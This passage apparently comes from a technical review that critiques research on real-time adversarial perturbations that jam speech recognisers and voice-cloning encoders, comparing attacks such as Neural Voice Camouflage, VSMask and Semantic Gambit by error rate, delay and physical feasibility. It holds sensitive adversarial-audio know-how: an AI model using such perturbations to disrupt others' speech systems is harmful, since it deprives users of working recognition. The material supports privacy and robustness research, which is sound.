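Speech collections usually come without time stamps, so there is no separate transcript for each half second. Chiquier and colleagues therefore slide the network along the recording, join the pieces of perturbation and compute the loss for the whole transcript. Training on 100 hours of LibriSpeech took about two days on eight graphics cards, but the attack itself needs only one pass through the network for each half second.

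The attack targeted a version of DeepSpeech, with every sample of the perturbation capped at 0.8% of the speech's peak, or −42 dB. The paper compares the result to the sound of a quiet air conditioner. People who transcribed the attacked speech made only 4% more errors than people who transcribed clean speech.

| Added sound | Cap, as a share of the speech's peak | WER | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
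| None | | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| White noise | 0.8% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| White noise | 10% | 47.1% | 23.3% |
| PGD on past speech, played over later speech | 0.8% | 20.5% | 7.8% |
| Forecast perturbation | 0.8% | 80.2% | 51.4% |
| PGD on the complete recording | 0.8% | 100.9% | 68.4% |

The forecast perturbation did more damage than white noise with over twelve times its amplitude. The most informative comparison is with what Chiquier and colleagues call online PGD, which computes the ideal perturbation for the speech just heard and plays it over the speech that follows. Online PGD raised the WER by only nine points over clean speech, even though the test favoured it by ignoring its computing time, which was more than three seconds for two seconds of speech. So a perturbation made for one stretch of speech transfers poorly even to what the same person says next.

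The paper's abstract says that the attack jams DeepSpeech 3.9 times more than the baselines. That figure is the ratio of total error rates, 80.2% to 20.5%, which include the errors DeepSpeech makes without any attack. The attack itself adds 69 percentage points to the error rate and the baselines add nine, a ratio of about 7.5.

The forecast perturbation also did 77% as much damage as PGD on the complete recording. This ratio does not isolate the effect of hearing only a prefix, because PGD could alter the whole recording, while the forecasting network could not alter the first 2.5 seconds, a quarter of a ten-second utterance. PGD was also limited, since it ran for only ten rounds and a longer search might have done more damage.

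None of the rows is a universal perturbation. The original table labels white noise "Uni. Noise", short for uniform noise, which is random and not optimised. So the main results show that the network outperforms noise and outdated perturbations by a wide margin, but they don't show how much observing the speech contributes to its performance.

### Playing one speaker's perturbation over another's speech

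Chiquier and colleagues tested this by taking the perturbation the network had made for one speaker's recording and adding it to another speaker's, repeating or cutting it to fit. The WER dropped from 80.2% to 35.0% and the character error rate from 51.4% to 19.9%.

A swapped perturbation still did 22 points more damage than white noise at the same cap, so the network's sounds also disrupt speech they were not made for. The other 45 points, about two thirds of the total damage, appear only when the perturbation is paired with the recording it was made for. This is good evidence that the network adapts to its input.

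The swap does not show what the network adapts to, because it changes the voice, the words, the pace and the position of every pause at once. A perturbation might fail on another recording because it no longer lines up with the syllables, or because it suits a deeper voice. Testing it on a different recording of the same speaker would separate the effect of the voice from the rest. In spectrograms, the perturbations resemble formants, the bands of strong frequencies that distinguish vowels, so the network may be adding something like false vowels in a pattern that suits the speaker. That would require much less prediction than matching the upcoming words.

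A swapped perturbation is also a poor substitute for a universal one. The network shaped it for a particular prefix, so part of its energy is wasted on other speech, while a universal perturbation puts all its energy into weak points that most speech shares. In the example with the gradient parts m, c and u, the matching perturbation gets 71% of the largest possible rise in loss. A universal one gets 50%, but a swapped one gets only 35% because its c belongs to the wrong recording. Swapping therefore halves the effect, while an attacker who heard nothing and used a universal perturbation would lose only about 30% of it.

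The 45 points therefore probably overstate how much the network gains over the best fixed sound. Measuring that gain would require a comparison with a universal perturbation trained against the same recogniser with the same cap, which Chiquier and colleagues did not include.

### Delay

A longer delay leaves the attacker with less information about the same stretch of speech. Chiquier and colleagues measured the effect in two ways.

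They first trained a network for zero delay and played its output late. The word error rate dropped as the delay grew, partly because a perturbation that starts later covers less speech. But the error rate fell further than it would have if it had shrunk in proportion to the time covered. They take this to suggest that the network predicts important features of the upcoming speech. The extra drop does rule out a steady hum, which would work equally well half a second later, but a perturbation that only followed the rhythm of the syllables would also work less well when played late. The drop was moderate, so an attacker whose equipment is slightly slower than planned would still keep some of the effect.

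The network in this first test wasn't trained to account for the delay, so the result reflects both the difficulty of predicting speech further ahead and the poor timing of the sounds. For the second test they trained a new network for each delay. Each network could then produce sounds suited to the moment they would play, but the WER still dropped as the delay increased. Among the delays that left time for recording and playback (0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 seconds), the shortest worked best. The network's computation takes up little of this time, so an attacker who wanted to shorten the delay would have to improve the audio equipment more than the network.

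### Which words survive

The attack lowered recognition of most words, but by very different amounts. Common words such as "the", "our" and "they" were the hardest to disrupt, and long words were generally easier than short ones. Recognition fell most for "remembered", which became almost unrecognisable, while "held" and "often" were unaffected.

Chiquier and colleagues suggest that long words have more structure in time for the network to predict. Another, simpler explanation is that a word counts as wrong if any of its letters is wrong, so long words have more chances to fail. If every letter independently had a 90% chance of being transcribed correctly, a three-letter word would be correct 73% of the time and a ten-letter word such as "remembered" only 35% of the time. This effect doesn't require forecasting, so a universal perturbation might show the same pattern. Common words also tend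 to be short, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from that of frequency.

This pattern helps someone who wants to keep a conversation private. Common words reveal little about the topic, so a transcript that keeps them and loses the longer words contains less information than its WER suggests. The exceptions matter more to a person who relies on the system, because a short word can be the sensitive part of a sentence.

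There is much less evidence from real rooms than from audio files. Chiquier and colleagues recorded a person speaking in two places while loudspeakers played the perturbation. They present a few of the resulting transcripts but no error rate. They did not simulate echoes during training, which they considered unnecessary because strong echoes already cause good recognisers to fail. If so, the room rather than the perturbation may have caused some of the errors in these transcripts.

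### A fixed opening followed by a forecast

The 2.5 clean seconds at the start are a bigger problem when a short sample is all that an eavesdropper needs. Voice cloning software can imitate a person from a few words. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *VSMask*, adapted the forecasting network to protect speakers against such software. Their victim model is the speaker encoder E, the part of a cloning program that turns a recording into a vector describing the voice. The network looks for a perturbation that minimises

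L(E(x + δ), E(y)) − λ · L(E(x + δ), E(x))

where L is the mean squared difference between two vectors and y is a recording of some other person. The first term pulls the encoded voice towards that person's and the second pushes it away from the real speaker's. The clone then sounds like somebody else.

The system hears 1.25 seconds of speech and, after a delay of 0.4 seconds, plays 0.4 seconds of perturbation. This would leave the first 1.65 seconds exposed, and a cloner could extract and use them. Wang and colleagues cover this gap with a universal perturbation, which they call a header. The attack therefore uses no information about the utterance until 1.65 seconds in, when it starts to use the prefix it has observed.

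| Attack | Speech heard before each step | Delay | Sound produced | Time before the first forecast sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Everything since the clip began | 0.01 s | Up to five bursts of 0.01 s | Almost none |
| Chiquier and colleagues | The last 2 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Wang and colleagues | The last 1.25 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s | 1.65 s, covered by the header |

Wang and colleagues also know who will speak, which the table doesn't show. They train a separate network for each user on clean samples of that person's voice, whereas Chiquier and colleagues trained one network for all speakers.

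Without protection, 86% to 93% of the cloned samples passed as the real speaker in an automatic verification system. When Wang and colleagues repeated the header in a loop as a purely universal defence, 9% to 13% still passed. None passed with the forecasting network or with PGD on the complete recording. Passing required a similarity score of at least 0.25, and the clones averaged 0.16 to 0.20 with the loop, 0.06 to 0.10 with the forecast and 0.05 to 0.09 with PGD.

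This comparison includes an optimised fixed sound, which Chiquier and colleagues' work lacked. The forecast outperformed this loop even though the loop had a 20% higher cap. A stronger loop may have been possible, since Wang and colleagues optimised theirs to cover 1.65 seconds of speech and repeated it over longer recordings. They say longer loops tended to fit the training speech too closely.

The forecast performed nearly as well as the attack with full information. One plausible reason is that a voice changes much less from one second to the next than the words do, so the first 1.25 seconds contain most of the information that a defence against cloning needs. If that is right, the result is weak evidence about speech recognition, where the attacker has to make the victim model get words wrong that the attacker has not heard.

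Wang and colleagues also tested the system in one quiet room, with the speech at about 75 decibels. No clone passed verification once the perturbation reached 50 decibels. Ordinary hardware would be fast enough to finish the computation within the delay, because the network takes about 13 milliseconds on a common processor and converting between sound and spectrogram takes about 200 milliseconds.

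### Real-time protection since 2025

Several newer systems protect live speech without forecasting anything. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) introduces AudioShield, which is meant to keep surveillance software from transcribing calls. It uses universal perturbations, so it observes none of the current utterance. The stated reason for using them is that they avoid a new search for each recording. This is an advantage over PGD but not over a forecasting network, which doesn't search during the attack either. The paper reports average protection rates of 87.5% in real-time tests and 69% over the air.

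*SafeSpeech* (2025), a defence against voice cloning, computes one perturbation from a sample of the user's voice, then pads or cuts it to fit whatever the user says next. The system observes nothing of the current utterance, and its perturbation is universal only for that person's speech. *SafeSpeech* reports that preparing for a new speaker takes 14 seconds on average, compared with about 300 seconds for VSMask. Once VSMask has trained its network, however, it needs only about 0.2 seconds to respond to new speech.

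The live mode of *ClearMask* (2025), another defence against cloning, is harder to classify. It passes the speech through a frequency filter and adds artificial reverberation, with a delay of milliseconds. The change in the waveform depends on the current speech, because weakening a frequency band removes more sound when that band is loud. But the filter is the same for every utterance, so the system does not use the incoming speech to choose a better disturbance. The system also has to process the audio before it leaves the device, because a loudspeaker in a room can add sound to a voice but cannot filter the voice itself.

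Xie and colleagues continued with forecasting in 2026. They rebuilt Chiquier and colleagues' network for comparison and gave their own network a second input, a language model's prediction of the upcoming words.

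## Forecasting the coming words, and all three levels compared

Chiquier and colleagues' network learned about English only from its training recordings. Xie and colleagues instead use a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how passages usually continue. Their attack, Semantic Gambit, predicts the speaker's next words and uses the prediction to shape the perturbation. They compared it with a universal perturbation, two prefix-observing attacks that use only sound, and PGD on the complete recording, all against the same recogniser and at the same loudness. The experiment covers all three levels of information about the speech, but the results don't follow the expected order.

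### From a few words to a perturbation

When the prefix ends, the attacker runs three programs in turn. The victim model transcribes the prefix. Llama 3, an openly available language model from Meta with eight billion parameters, extends the transcript by up to 15 tokens, about as much text as three seconds of an audiobook contain. A much smaller network, the generator, then takes in the recorded sound, the transcript and the predicted text, and outputs three seconds of perturbation in one pass:

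δ = G(x_p, y_p ⊕ y_f), where y_p = M(x_p) and y_f = L(y_p)

Here x_p is the sound of the prefix, M is the victim model, L is the language model, G is the generator, and ⊕ joins the two pieces of text.

Suppose the speaker has said "she opened the door and", and Llama predicts "walked into the room". If the speaker instead says "called her brother", every predicted word is wrong, but the generator still produces a perturbation. Each character in the generator's input carries a marker that shows whether it comes from the transcript or the forecast. The generator's first layers use attention to relate the characters and the frames of sound to one another. The later layers compress the result into 16 vectors and turn these into a waveform.

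Xie and colleagues train the generator much as Chiquier and colleagues trained theirs, by adjusting it to raise the victim model's CTC loss on complete utterances. The language model and the victim model stay fixed. If forecasts misled the generator too often, it would learn to rely more on the sound. Xie and colleagues made four passes over about 28,500 LibriSpeech utterances and trained a separate generator for each combination of prefix length and delay.

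### What the forecast adds

Xie and colleagues say that Semantic Gambit breaks the information barrier that limits live attacks. But Llama computes the forecast from the prefix alone, so the forecast tells an attacker who has the prefix nothing further about what this speaker will say. In the terms of information theory,

I(x★ ; φ(x_p) | x_p) = 0

where x★ is the speech in the target window and φ(x_p) is the forecast. This is true even if the language model picks its words partly at random, because its random choices don't depend on the later speech.

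The forecast adds knowledge of English. Someone who hears "ladies and" expects "gentlemen" because they have heard the phrase before. The generator could learn such regularities in principle, but it has only 7.3 million parameters, about a thousandth of Llama's, and 100 hours of audiobooks to learn from. The language model thus improves the attacker's rule f, but it doesn't change the observation H(x) or the best result an attacker can achieve. Semantic Gambit can still show that attacks with smaller networks fell well short of that best result, which is useful for judging the risk to live speech.

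Xie and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the attack works "not by hearing more, but by knowing more". They also prefer text because the perturbation, once playing, spoils the sound at the attacker's microphone but can't alter a forecast the attacker has already computed. The perturbation can't alter the prefix already recorded in the attacker's memory either, so this reason gives text no advantage over the stored sound.

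### The average results

The test used Wav2Vec 2.0 and LibriSpeech, where the clean error rate is about 2%. Every attack could change three seconds of each recording at an SNR of 20 dB. Xie and colleagues tried prefixes of one, two, three and four seconds, each with delays of 0, 0.5 and 1 second, for a total of 12 settings.

The sound-only version of Semantic Gambit uses the same generator but receives zeros in place of all text. An "oracle" version receives the victim model's own transcript of the clean target window instead of Llama's guess, so its forecast is nearly perfect. Xie and colleagues also rebuilt Neural Voice Camouflage, Chiquier and colleagues' network, for the new victim model and loudness limit. The table gives the WER for each delay, averaged over the four prefix lengths.

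| Attack | What it knows of the utterance | No delay | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | Nothing | 13.8% | 13.9% | 12.2% |
| Neural Voice Camouflage, rebuilt | Prefix | 6.1% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| Semantic Gambit, sound only | Prefix | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| Semantic Gambit | Prefix | 27.9% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Oracle | Prefix and the words in the window | 17.9% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
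| PGD | Everything | 14.2% | 13.6% | 12.8% |

With no delay, the results rise from 13.8% to 15.6% to 27.9%, which Xie and colleagues describe as an information hierarchy. Only the first step involves hearing more of the utterance, and it adds 1.8 points on average. With prefixes of one and two seconds, the universal perturbation did better than the sound-only attack. The other 12.3 points come from adding text, with the attacker hearing exactly the same speech.

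It is less clear which text helps. The sound-only version lacks both the forecast and the transcript of the prefix, so the 12-point gain might come partly or entirely from the transcript. Testing a generator with the transcript but no forecast would separate their effects, and testing one with a forecast for a different sentence would show whether the predicted words matter at all. Xie and colleagues don't report either test or how often Llama's predictions were right.

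Xie and colleagues also tried three other generators that receive the same sound and text but combine them differently. Without delay, these averaged between 18% and 20%, only a few points above the sound-only attack, so most of the gain from text appeared in one of the four designs. They attribute that design's lead to its early attention layers, which let sound and text interact before compression. That may be right, but the scores they give for this design are the main results. If they chose it because of these scores, some of its lead may be luck.

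### The time the forecast takes

The best-known figure from the experiment, a WER of 35.6%, comes from a one-second prefix and no delay. The abstract calls this a three-fold increase over the state of the art, meaning the rebuilt Neural Voice Camouflage. In that setting, Neural Voice Camouflage reached 12.2% and the universal perturbation reached 17.4%, so the increase over the strongest earlier kind of attack possible in live speech was about two-fold.

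But no live attack can start without delay. On a data-centre graphics card, Xie and colleagues measured 6 milliseconds for the transcript, 654 for the forecast and 3 for the generator. The total ranged from 564 to 729 milliseconds, so even the fastest run took longer than the half-second delay they say is already realistic on current hardware. Of the delays they tested, only the one-second delay is long enough for this processing. At that delay, Semantic Gambit's WER was between 11.3% and just under 19%, depending on the prefix.

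These times leave out recording and playback. Chiquier and colleagues' half-second delay left 486 milliseconds for the equipment. With the same allowance, Semantic Gambit would need about 1.15 seconds, longer than any delay in the experiment.

The sound-only attack doesn't have to wait for Llama, so it could run with a delay of half a second under this allowance. Its average WER at that delay was 17.1%, compared with 17.0% for the full attack at one second. This comparison is rough because the two attacks disturb slightly different stretches of speech, but it suggests that the time the forecast takes can cancel its benefit.

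The obstacle is an engineering problem. Llama took about 44 milliseconds per predicted token, which a smaller model or faster software could greatly reduce. If the forecast took 100 milliseconds, Semantic Gambit could run at nearly the same delay as the sound-only attack. At a half-second delay, it averaged 19.2%, two points higher than without text. The much larger gain without delay would remain unattainable because recording and playback always take time.

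### Why PGD is not a ceiling

Semantic Gambit did more damage than PGD in 11 of the 12 settings, although PGD had the complete recording and the correct transcript. Xie and colleagues call PGD an upper limit for gradient-based attacks and conclude that the language model makes up for the information a live attacker lacks.

A simpler conclusion is that this version of PGD was weak. More information cannot lower the best achievable result, so in the setting where Semantic Gambit reached 35.6%, the best full-waveform attack must reach at least that much. PGD reached only 17.0%. Language also can't explain why the sound-only attack beat PGD in eight settings, or why the universal perturbation, which uses neither the prefix nor a language model, beat it in three.

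PGD may have stopped too early. Xie and colleagues ran 40 steps for each recording, while *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) used 100 and *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022), which attacks Whisper, used 200. Each of Xie and colleagues' steps was a fifth as long as the largest permitted perturbation, so 40 steps were enough to cross the permitted range several times, but may still have been too few to find a good perturbation within it.

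The CTC loss is another possible cause, because it can rise without any new word errors. The generators trained on the same loss and did better, but it could still have affected them differently. A generator that must work on thousands of recordings can't target one word as closely as PGD can, and may have to cause broader damage. Comparing the final losses would settle the question. If PGD reached a higher loss than Semantic Gambit but a lower WER, the loss was a poor proxy for word errors. If its loss was lower too, PGD's search failed to raise the loss enough. Xie and colleagues do not report PGD's losses.

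Results from other studies suggest that PGD can do much better. In *DistriBlock* (2023), which proposes a way to detect adversarial audio, untargeted PGD raised the WER of two wav2vec recognisers to 90% and 102% at an SNR of 25 dB. That attack could alter the whole recording, but the sound it added was quieter at any moment than in Xie and colleagues' attack. If PGD can make a recogniser get nearly every word wrong at 25 dB, it should be able to do the same within a three-second window at 20 dB. This would give a WER of about 30% in a ten-second recording, twice what Xie and colleagues' PGD achieved. The recognisers and recordings differ, so this is only an indication.

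A better reference would start PGD from Semantic Gambit's perturbation and keep whichever of the two perturbations did more damage. Its score could never be lower than Semantic Gambit's, and any gain would show how much the live attacker lost by not hearing the rest of the speech.

### When correct words help less than guesses

The oracle is also a doubtful upper limit, because Semantic Gambit beat it in nine of the 12 settings, including all four without delay. An oracle attacker could ignore the true words and play Semantic Gambit's perturbation, so the oracle's lower scores must come from how its generator learned to use the text.

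Xie and colleagues suggest that Llama's mistakes were useful. A generator that always receives the correct words may fit its perturbations too closely to them, while one that receives plausible guesses learns to disrupt many possible continuations. This explanation resembles Chiquier and colleagues' idea of hedging and could be right, but it fits less well with the results at a one-second delay, where the oracle did better in three of the four settings. The oracle's WER with a two-second prefix also rose from 14.5% to 23.4% when the delay grew from half a second to one second, which a lack of variety in the text wouldn't explain.

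Neural Voice Camouflage did far worse than in its original tests against DeepSpeech. With a two-second prefix and no delay, the rebuilt version reached 2.16%, compared with 2.02% for clean speech, so it was about as harmless as white noise even though the network had been trained specifically against this recogniser. Xie and colleagues' own sound-only generator received the same kind of input and reached 12.6% in that setting, and the universal perturbation did better than the rebuilt network in all 12 settings without receiving any input. The old design's failure to adapt to the new conditions is therefore a more likely explanation for its low scores than the one Xie and colleagues give, that an attacker can do little with sound alone. The design had originally produced half a second of sound at a time against a different recogniser, and it may have needed other training settings.

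### How much the scores vary by chance

Xie and colleagues trained each generator once, from one fixed random seed. They give 95% confidence intervals, but for a different average, in which every utterance counts equally. By this measure, the headline setting has a WER of 49.6% (interval 47.3% to 51.9%). The intervals reflect how much the result would vary with another sample of test recordings, but not how much it would vary if the generator were retrained.

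The published figures suggest that this second kind of variation is considerable. With a one-second prefix and a half-second delay, Semantic Gambit has a WER of 16.3% in the main results but 19.3% in the comparison of generator designs. Xie and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could come from a second training run. In the same setting, the sound-only attack beat Semantic Gambit by more than three points in the main results, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. They suspect that an interaction with the part of the network that compresses sound and text is the cause. They also acknowledge that all their generator designs gave unstable results with a delay, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimising attacks on CTC models.

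The experiment contains a fairer test of the value of hearing more, though Xie and colleagues don't discuss it. A one-second prefix with a one-second delay and a two-second prefix without delay have the same target window, from 2.0 to 5.0 seconds. The same recordings are long enough for both settings, and the clean error rates match to two decimals. Both attackers disturb the same speech at the same loudness, but one has heard one more second of the recording. The experiment has three such pairs of settings.

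| Window | Speech heard | Semantic Gambit | Sound only | Oracle | Universal | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 s | 1 s | 18.89% | 14.52% | 21.42% | 17.21% | 14.58% |
| 2–5 s | 2 s | 32.72% | 12.58% | 19.01% | 14.45% | 14.46% |
| 3–6 s | 2 s | 18.95% | 13.42% | 23.40% | 10.62% | 13.17% |
| 3–6 s | 3 s | 22.69% | 14.82% | 16.47% | 13.14% | 13.21% |
| 4–7 s | 3 s | 11.32% | 11.11% | 12.94% | 9.99% | 12.02% |
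| 4–7 s | 4 s | 20.57% | 19.85% | 12.44% | 10.05% | 12.18% |

PGD and the universal attack don't use the prefix, so each attack's scores should be the same within a pair. PGD's scores are nearly the same, which confirms that the task is the same. The universal perturbation's scores differ by up to 2.8 points, and information can't explain the difference.

Semantic Gambit gained 13.8, 3.7 and 9.3 points from the additional second, the best evidence in the experiment that recent speech helps an attacker. The sound-only attack lost two points in the first pair and gained one and nine in the others, while the oracle got worse in all three. The three alternative generators, which also use the forecast, add nine more comparisons. WER was higher with the additional second in four of them and lower in five, in one case falling from 28.3% to 16.6%. Since an attacker can always ignore the last second,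 these drops must come from training.

With swings of this size, a single run can't establish a difference of two or three points between attacks. Semantic Gambit's lead of 20 points with a one-second prefix and no delay is larger than any of these swings, but its lead of three points over the sound-only attack at a one-second delay could easily disappear if Xie and colleagues retrained both.

### How much of a transcript three seconds can spoil

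WERs of 15% or 20% look low beside the 80% or 100% that other attacks achieve. Much of this is due to the window. Suppose a ten-second utterance has 30 words, spoken at an even pace. Nine of them fall within a three-second window. If the attack gets all nine wrong, leaves the others alone and inserts nothing, the WER is 9/30, or 30%. In general the limit is

WER ≤ 3 / T

for an utterance of T seconds with evenly spaced words, apart from the few errors the recogniser makes anyway. It is 75% for a four-second utterance and 15% for one of 20 seconds.

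An attack can exceed this limit in two ways. Wav2Vec 2.0 combines information from different times before it labels each frame, so a perturbation can cause errors in words just outside the window. The perturbation can also make the recogniser insert words, for example by splitting a long word into several.

Insertions seem to matter most for short recordings. Xie and colleagues also tested Semantic Gambit on Common Voice, whose clips last 5.3 seconds on average. With a one-second prefix and no delay, the attack raised the WER by 183 percentage points for the median clip. Substitutions and deletions together can't exceed 100%, so at least 83 points of the attacked rate for that clip come from insertions. The transcript was useless, but the attack didn't necessarily do five times as much damage as on LibriSpeech.

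The headline figure of 35.6% is calculated over all the words in the LibriSpeech test. Without insertions or damage outside the window, the attack could reach this figure only if the recordings averaged 8.4 seconds or less. Counting errors only within the window would show more directly how well each attack works there. Xie and colleagues do this only when they test perturbations on recognisers they did not train against.

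### Longer prefixes and longer utterances

With no delay, the WER under Semantic Gambit fell from 35.6% with a one-second prefix to 20.6% with four seconds. Surprisingly, the attack was weaker when the attacker had heard more. Xie and colleagues suggest that a longer stretch of clean speech may help the victim model keep transcribing correctly, and that the forecast may become less useful later in the utterance.

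The test recordings also changed. Each one had to be long enough to contain the prefix, the delay and the whole window, so a one-second prefix needed at least four seconds of speech and a four-second prefix at least seven. The number of recordings fell from 1,850 to 1,051. The shortest ones dropped out, and in those a three-second window covers most of the words. In the main setting, the median WER was 93.3% for utterances of 6 to 15 words and 27.2% for longer ones. Going from a one-second to a two-second prefix removed more than half of the shorter group, from 456 utterances to 194, but only 4% of the longer group. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to compare prefix lengths directly.

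The universal perturbation uses no prefix, yet its WER fell by 42%, from 17.4% to 10.1%. Semantic Gambit's WER also fell by 42%. The later window and the longer recordings could therefore account for Semantic Gambit's whole decline, even if the forecast remained just as useful.

Xie and colleagues base their second reason mainly on the sound-only attack, which rose from 15.2% to 19.9% while the advantage of adding text shrank from 20.5 points to 0.7. They attribute this to the growing number of possible continuations as the utterance goes on. But the forecast always starts where the prefix ends, and a language model usually predicts the next words better when it has seen more of the sentence. At about five tokens per second, a one-second prefix gives Llama roughly five tokens, and a four-second prefix gives it 20. If accurate predictions produced the gain from adding text, that gain should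 be smallest with the shortest prefix, but Xie and colleagues found it was largest there.

They also examined where the generator directs its attention. With a one-second prefix, it focused on a few positions in the sound and text, but with four seconds it spread its attention almost evenly over all 170 positions. To test whether the fixed set of 16 vectors was too small to summarise the longer input, they doubled it to 32. This lowered the WER at the three shorter prefixes and raised it slightly at the longest, from 20.6% to 21.3%. The enlarged version also did a little better with a four-second prefix than with a one-second one, so not every generator with text gets worse as the prefix grows. But the change also disturbed the part of the network that produces the waveform, so the test is inconclusive.

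To separate the causes, one could use only recordings of at least eight seconds, fix the window between the five- and eight-second marks, and let the attacker hear the last one, two, three or four seconds before it. Then only the amount of speech heard would change.

### Error rates from other studies

Semantic Gambit's 35.6% is not directly comparable with the 80.2% of the original Neural Voice Camouflage, or with the 100% that PGD reached on DeepSpeech2 in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021). Neural Voice Camouflage kept producing new sound until the speaker stopped, and PGD in the 2021 paper could alter the entire recording. Both also attacked older recognisers than Wav2Vec 2.0.

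The limits on loudness also differ. Over a whole ten-second recording of even loudness, Xie and colleagues' 20 dB within the window would count as about 25 dB, the level at which DeepSpeech2 failed completely. The two perturbations would have the same total energy, but Xie and colleagues' is concentrated in three seconds and, without insertions, can spoil only about 30% of the words. The 2022 study of Whisper limited PGD to 35 and 40 dB. At 35 dB, the perturbation's amplitude is less than a fifth of what 20 dB allows.

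The choice of victim model can matter as much as the loudness of the perturbation. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing* proposes defences that add random noise to the audio before recognition. PGD brought the WER of the undefended model to 100% at an SNR of 25 dB, but needed 10 to 15 dB to do the same against the defences, which means a perturbation with three to six times the amplitude.

To measure how much an attacker gains from hearing the speech, researchers would have to hold the recogniser, the recordings, the window and the loudness limit constant, which Xie and colleagues did better than any combination of earlier papers could. Researchers would also have to train each attack several times, run the full-waveform search until more steps stopped helping, and state the exact version of the recogniser. Xie and colleagues' description of the experiment names the base version of Wav2Vec 2.0,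 but the captions to some of their results name the larger one.

A single loudness limit can also favour one attack by accident. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* varies the limit and plots the WER against the SNR. Such curves for each attack would show how much quieter a full-waveform perturbation can be than a universal one for the same damage. That difference in decibels would be easier to interpret than a difference in WER, because the window caps the WER and inserted words can inflate it.

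## What each attack needs in practice

In most of these experiments, the researchers added the perturbation to an audio file at the right sample and volume, and the attacker knew which recogniser would receive it. A real attacker has to arrange all of this, and the difficulty depends partly on how much of the speech the attacker knows beforehand.

### Time

A full-waveform attacker has to finish computing the perturbation before the recogniser receives the recording, which rules out live speech in a room. A universal attacker computes it before anyone speaks. A prefix-observing attacker has to record, compute and play within the injection delay. Chiquier and colleagues allow half a second and expect their network to need about 50 milliseconds on ordinary hardware. Semantic Gambit's forecast alone takes longer than half a second.

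An attacker can take longer if the speech passes through their own software before reaching the recogniser. In *Whispering Under the Eaves*, Jin, Cao and colleagues run AudioShield on the caller's computer, where it alters the voice before the calling software receives it. This took 409 milliseconds in their live test, compared with about 6 milliseconds for adding a ready-made universal sound. The delay only makes the other person hear the call later, whereas in a room it would leave speech unperturbed.

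### Alignment

A perturbation made for one recording usually has to be aligned with it almost to the sample, which is easy in a file but very hard when the speech and the perturbation come from different sources. A universal sound can work from any starting point if the attacker trains it to, though this made it about ten percentage points less effective in the tests of looped sounds described earlier. A forecast perturbation falls between the two in how precisely it must be timed, because the network generates it for a particular stretch of speech.

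Even with perfect equipment, the perturbation's arrival time depends on where the victim's microphone is. Suppose the attacker's loudspeaker is two metres from the person speaking. A microphone next to that person picks up the perturbation about 6 milliseconds late relative to the speech, and one next to the loudspeaker picks it up about 6 milliseconds early. Either error is more than 90 samples, which is enough to ruin a sample-exact attack but is less than a third of a 20-millisecond DeepSpeech frame. Chiquier and colleagues' perturbations lost only part of their effect when they arrived late, so they may well tolerate an error of this size. Moving the loudspeaker to within 20 centimetres of the person would reduce the error to 0.6 milliseconds or less.

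### Loudness

An attacker with the complete recording can measure its energy and set the perturbation exactly 20 dB below it. A live attacker has to set the volume before hearing the speech. Xie and colleagues estimated the energy of upcoming speech from the preceding speech, using pairs of neighbouring three-second stretches in 1,263 LibriSpeech utterances. Their error was 1.3 dB at the median, which can make the perturbation's amplitude 16% too large, and 3.4 dB at the 90th percentile, which can make it 48% too large.

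All their attack results use the exact energy, so they do not show how much these errors would change the WER. The errors would probably be larger in conversation than in audiobooks, whose readers keep a fairly steady volume. A universal attacker has no prefix to measure, so it has to rely on a typical speaking volume.

The distance to the victim's microphone can matter more than the estimate of the speech. If the attacker sets the volume for a microphone equally far from the talker and the loudspeaker, but the microphone is one metre from the talker and two from the loudspeaker, the perturbation arrives about 6 dB too quiet relative to the speech in open space. With the distances reversed, it arrives about 6 dB too loud. In a room, reflections from the walls reduce these errors, but an attacker who doesn't know where the microphone is can't correct the remaining error, even by hearing more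 of the speech.

A louder perturbation can make up for some of the uncertainty, but people in the room would hear a louder noise. Chiquier and colleagues found that the error rate rose roughly linearly with the perturbation's loudness, up to about 2% of the speech's peak. Their main experiments used 0.8%, so an attacker could raise the volume by 8 dB before reaching that point.

### Files, rooms and distances

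The physical evidence is strongest for recordings prepared in advance. Yakura and Sakuma's music clips worked from half a metre away. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) describes Devil's Whisper, an attack that hid commands in music and succeeded with 98% of its target commands on assistants such as Google Home and Amazon Alexa. But the attack was very sensitive to volume, distance and the brand of loudspeaker.

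Jin and colleagues played ten recordings of AudioShield's output from a laptop to phones running three voice assistants. They counted a recording as protected if the assistant got at least half of the characters wrong.

| Assistant | 10 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Amazon Alexa | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Apple Siri | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

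These results give the 69% average mentioned earlier, but Jin and colleagues played each recording three times and kept the best result. If the three plays are independent, the success rate for a single play could be as low as 32%. The comparison also has no unprotected recordings, although distance alone causes some errors. An older universal perturbation worked better on Google Assistant at 20 centimetres than at 10, apparently because the assistant misheard more speech at the greater distance even without the perturbation.

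The looped universal sound described earlier worked from 30 centimetres, and *GhostPrefix* used distances of 10 to 20 centimetres. For prefix-observing attacks on speech recognition, Chiquier and colleagues give a few transcripts from real rooms but no distances or error rates. Gong and colleagues and Xie and colleagues tested only on audio files. Most of the measured distances are half a metre or less, which suits a phone on a desk better than a microphone in the middle of a conference table.

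### An unknown recogniser

An attacker without access to the victim model has to develop the attack on another recogniser and rely on it transferring. Xie and colleagues tested this with Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT, another CTC model that first learned from unlabelled speech. They trained the generator on one model and tested it on the other. The table gives the WER without injection delay, so it is higher than a live attacker should expect. The share of damage kept is the rise in WER on the new model divided by the rise on the model used for training, with both rises measured from the clean rate of about 2%.

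| Prefix | Trained on Wav2Vec 2.0 | Same attack on HuBERT | Damage kept | Trained on HuBERT | Same attack on Wav2Vec 2.0 | Damage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
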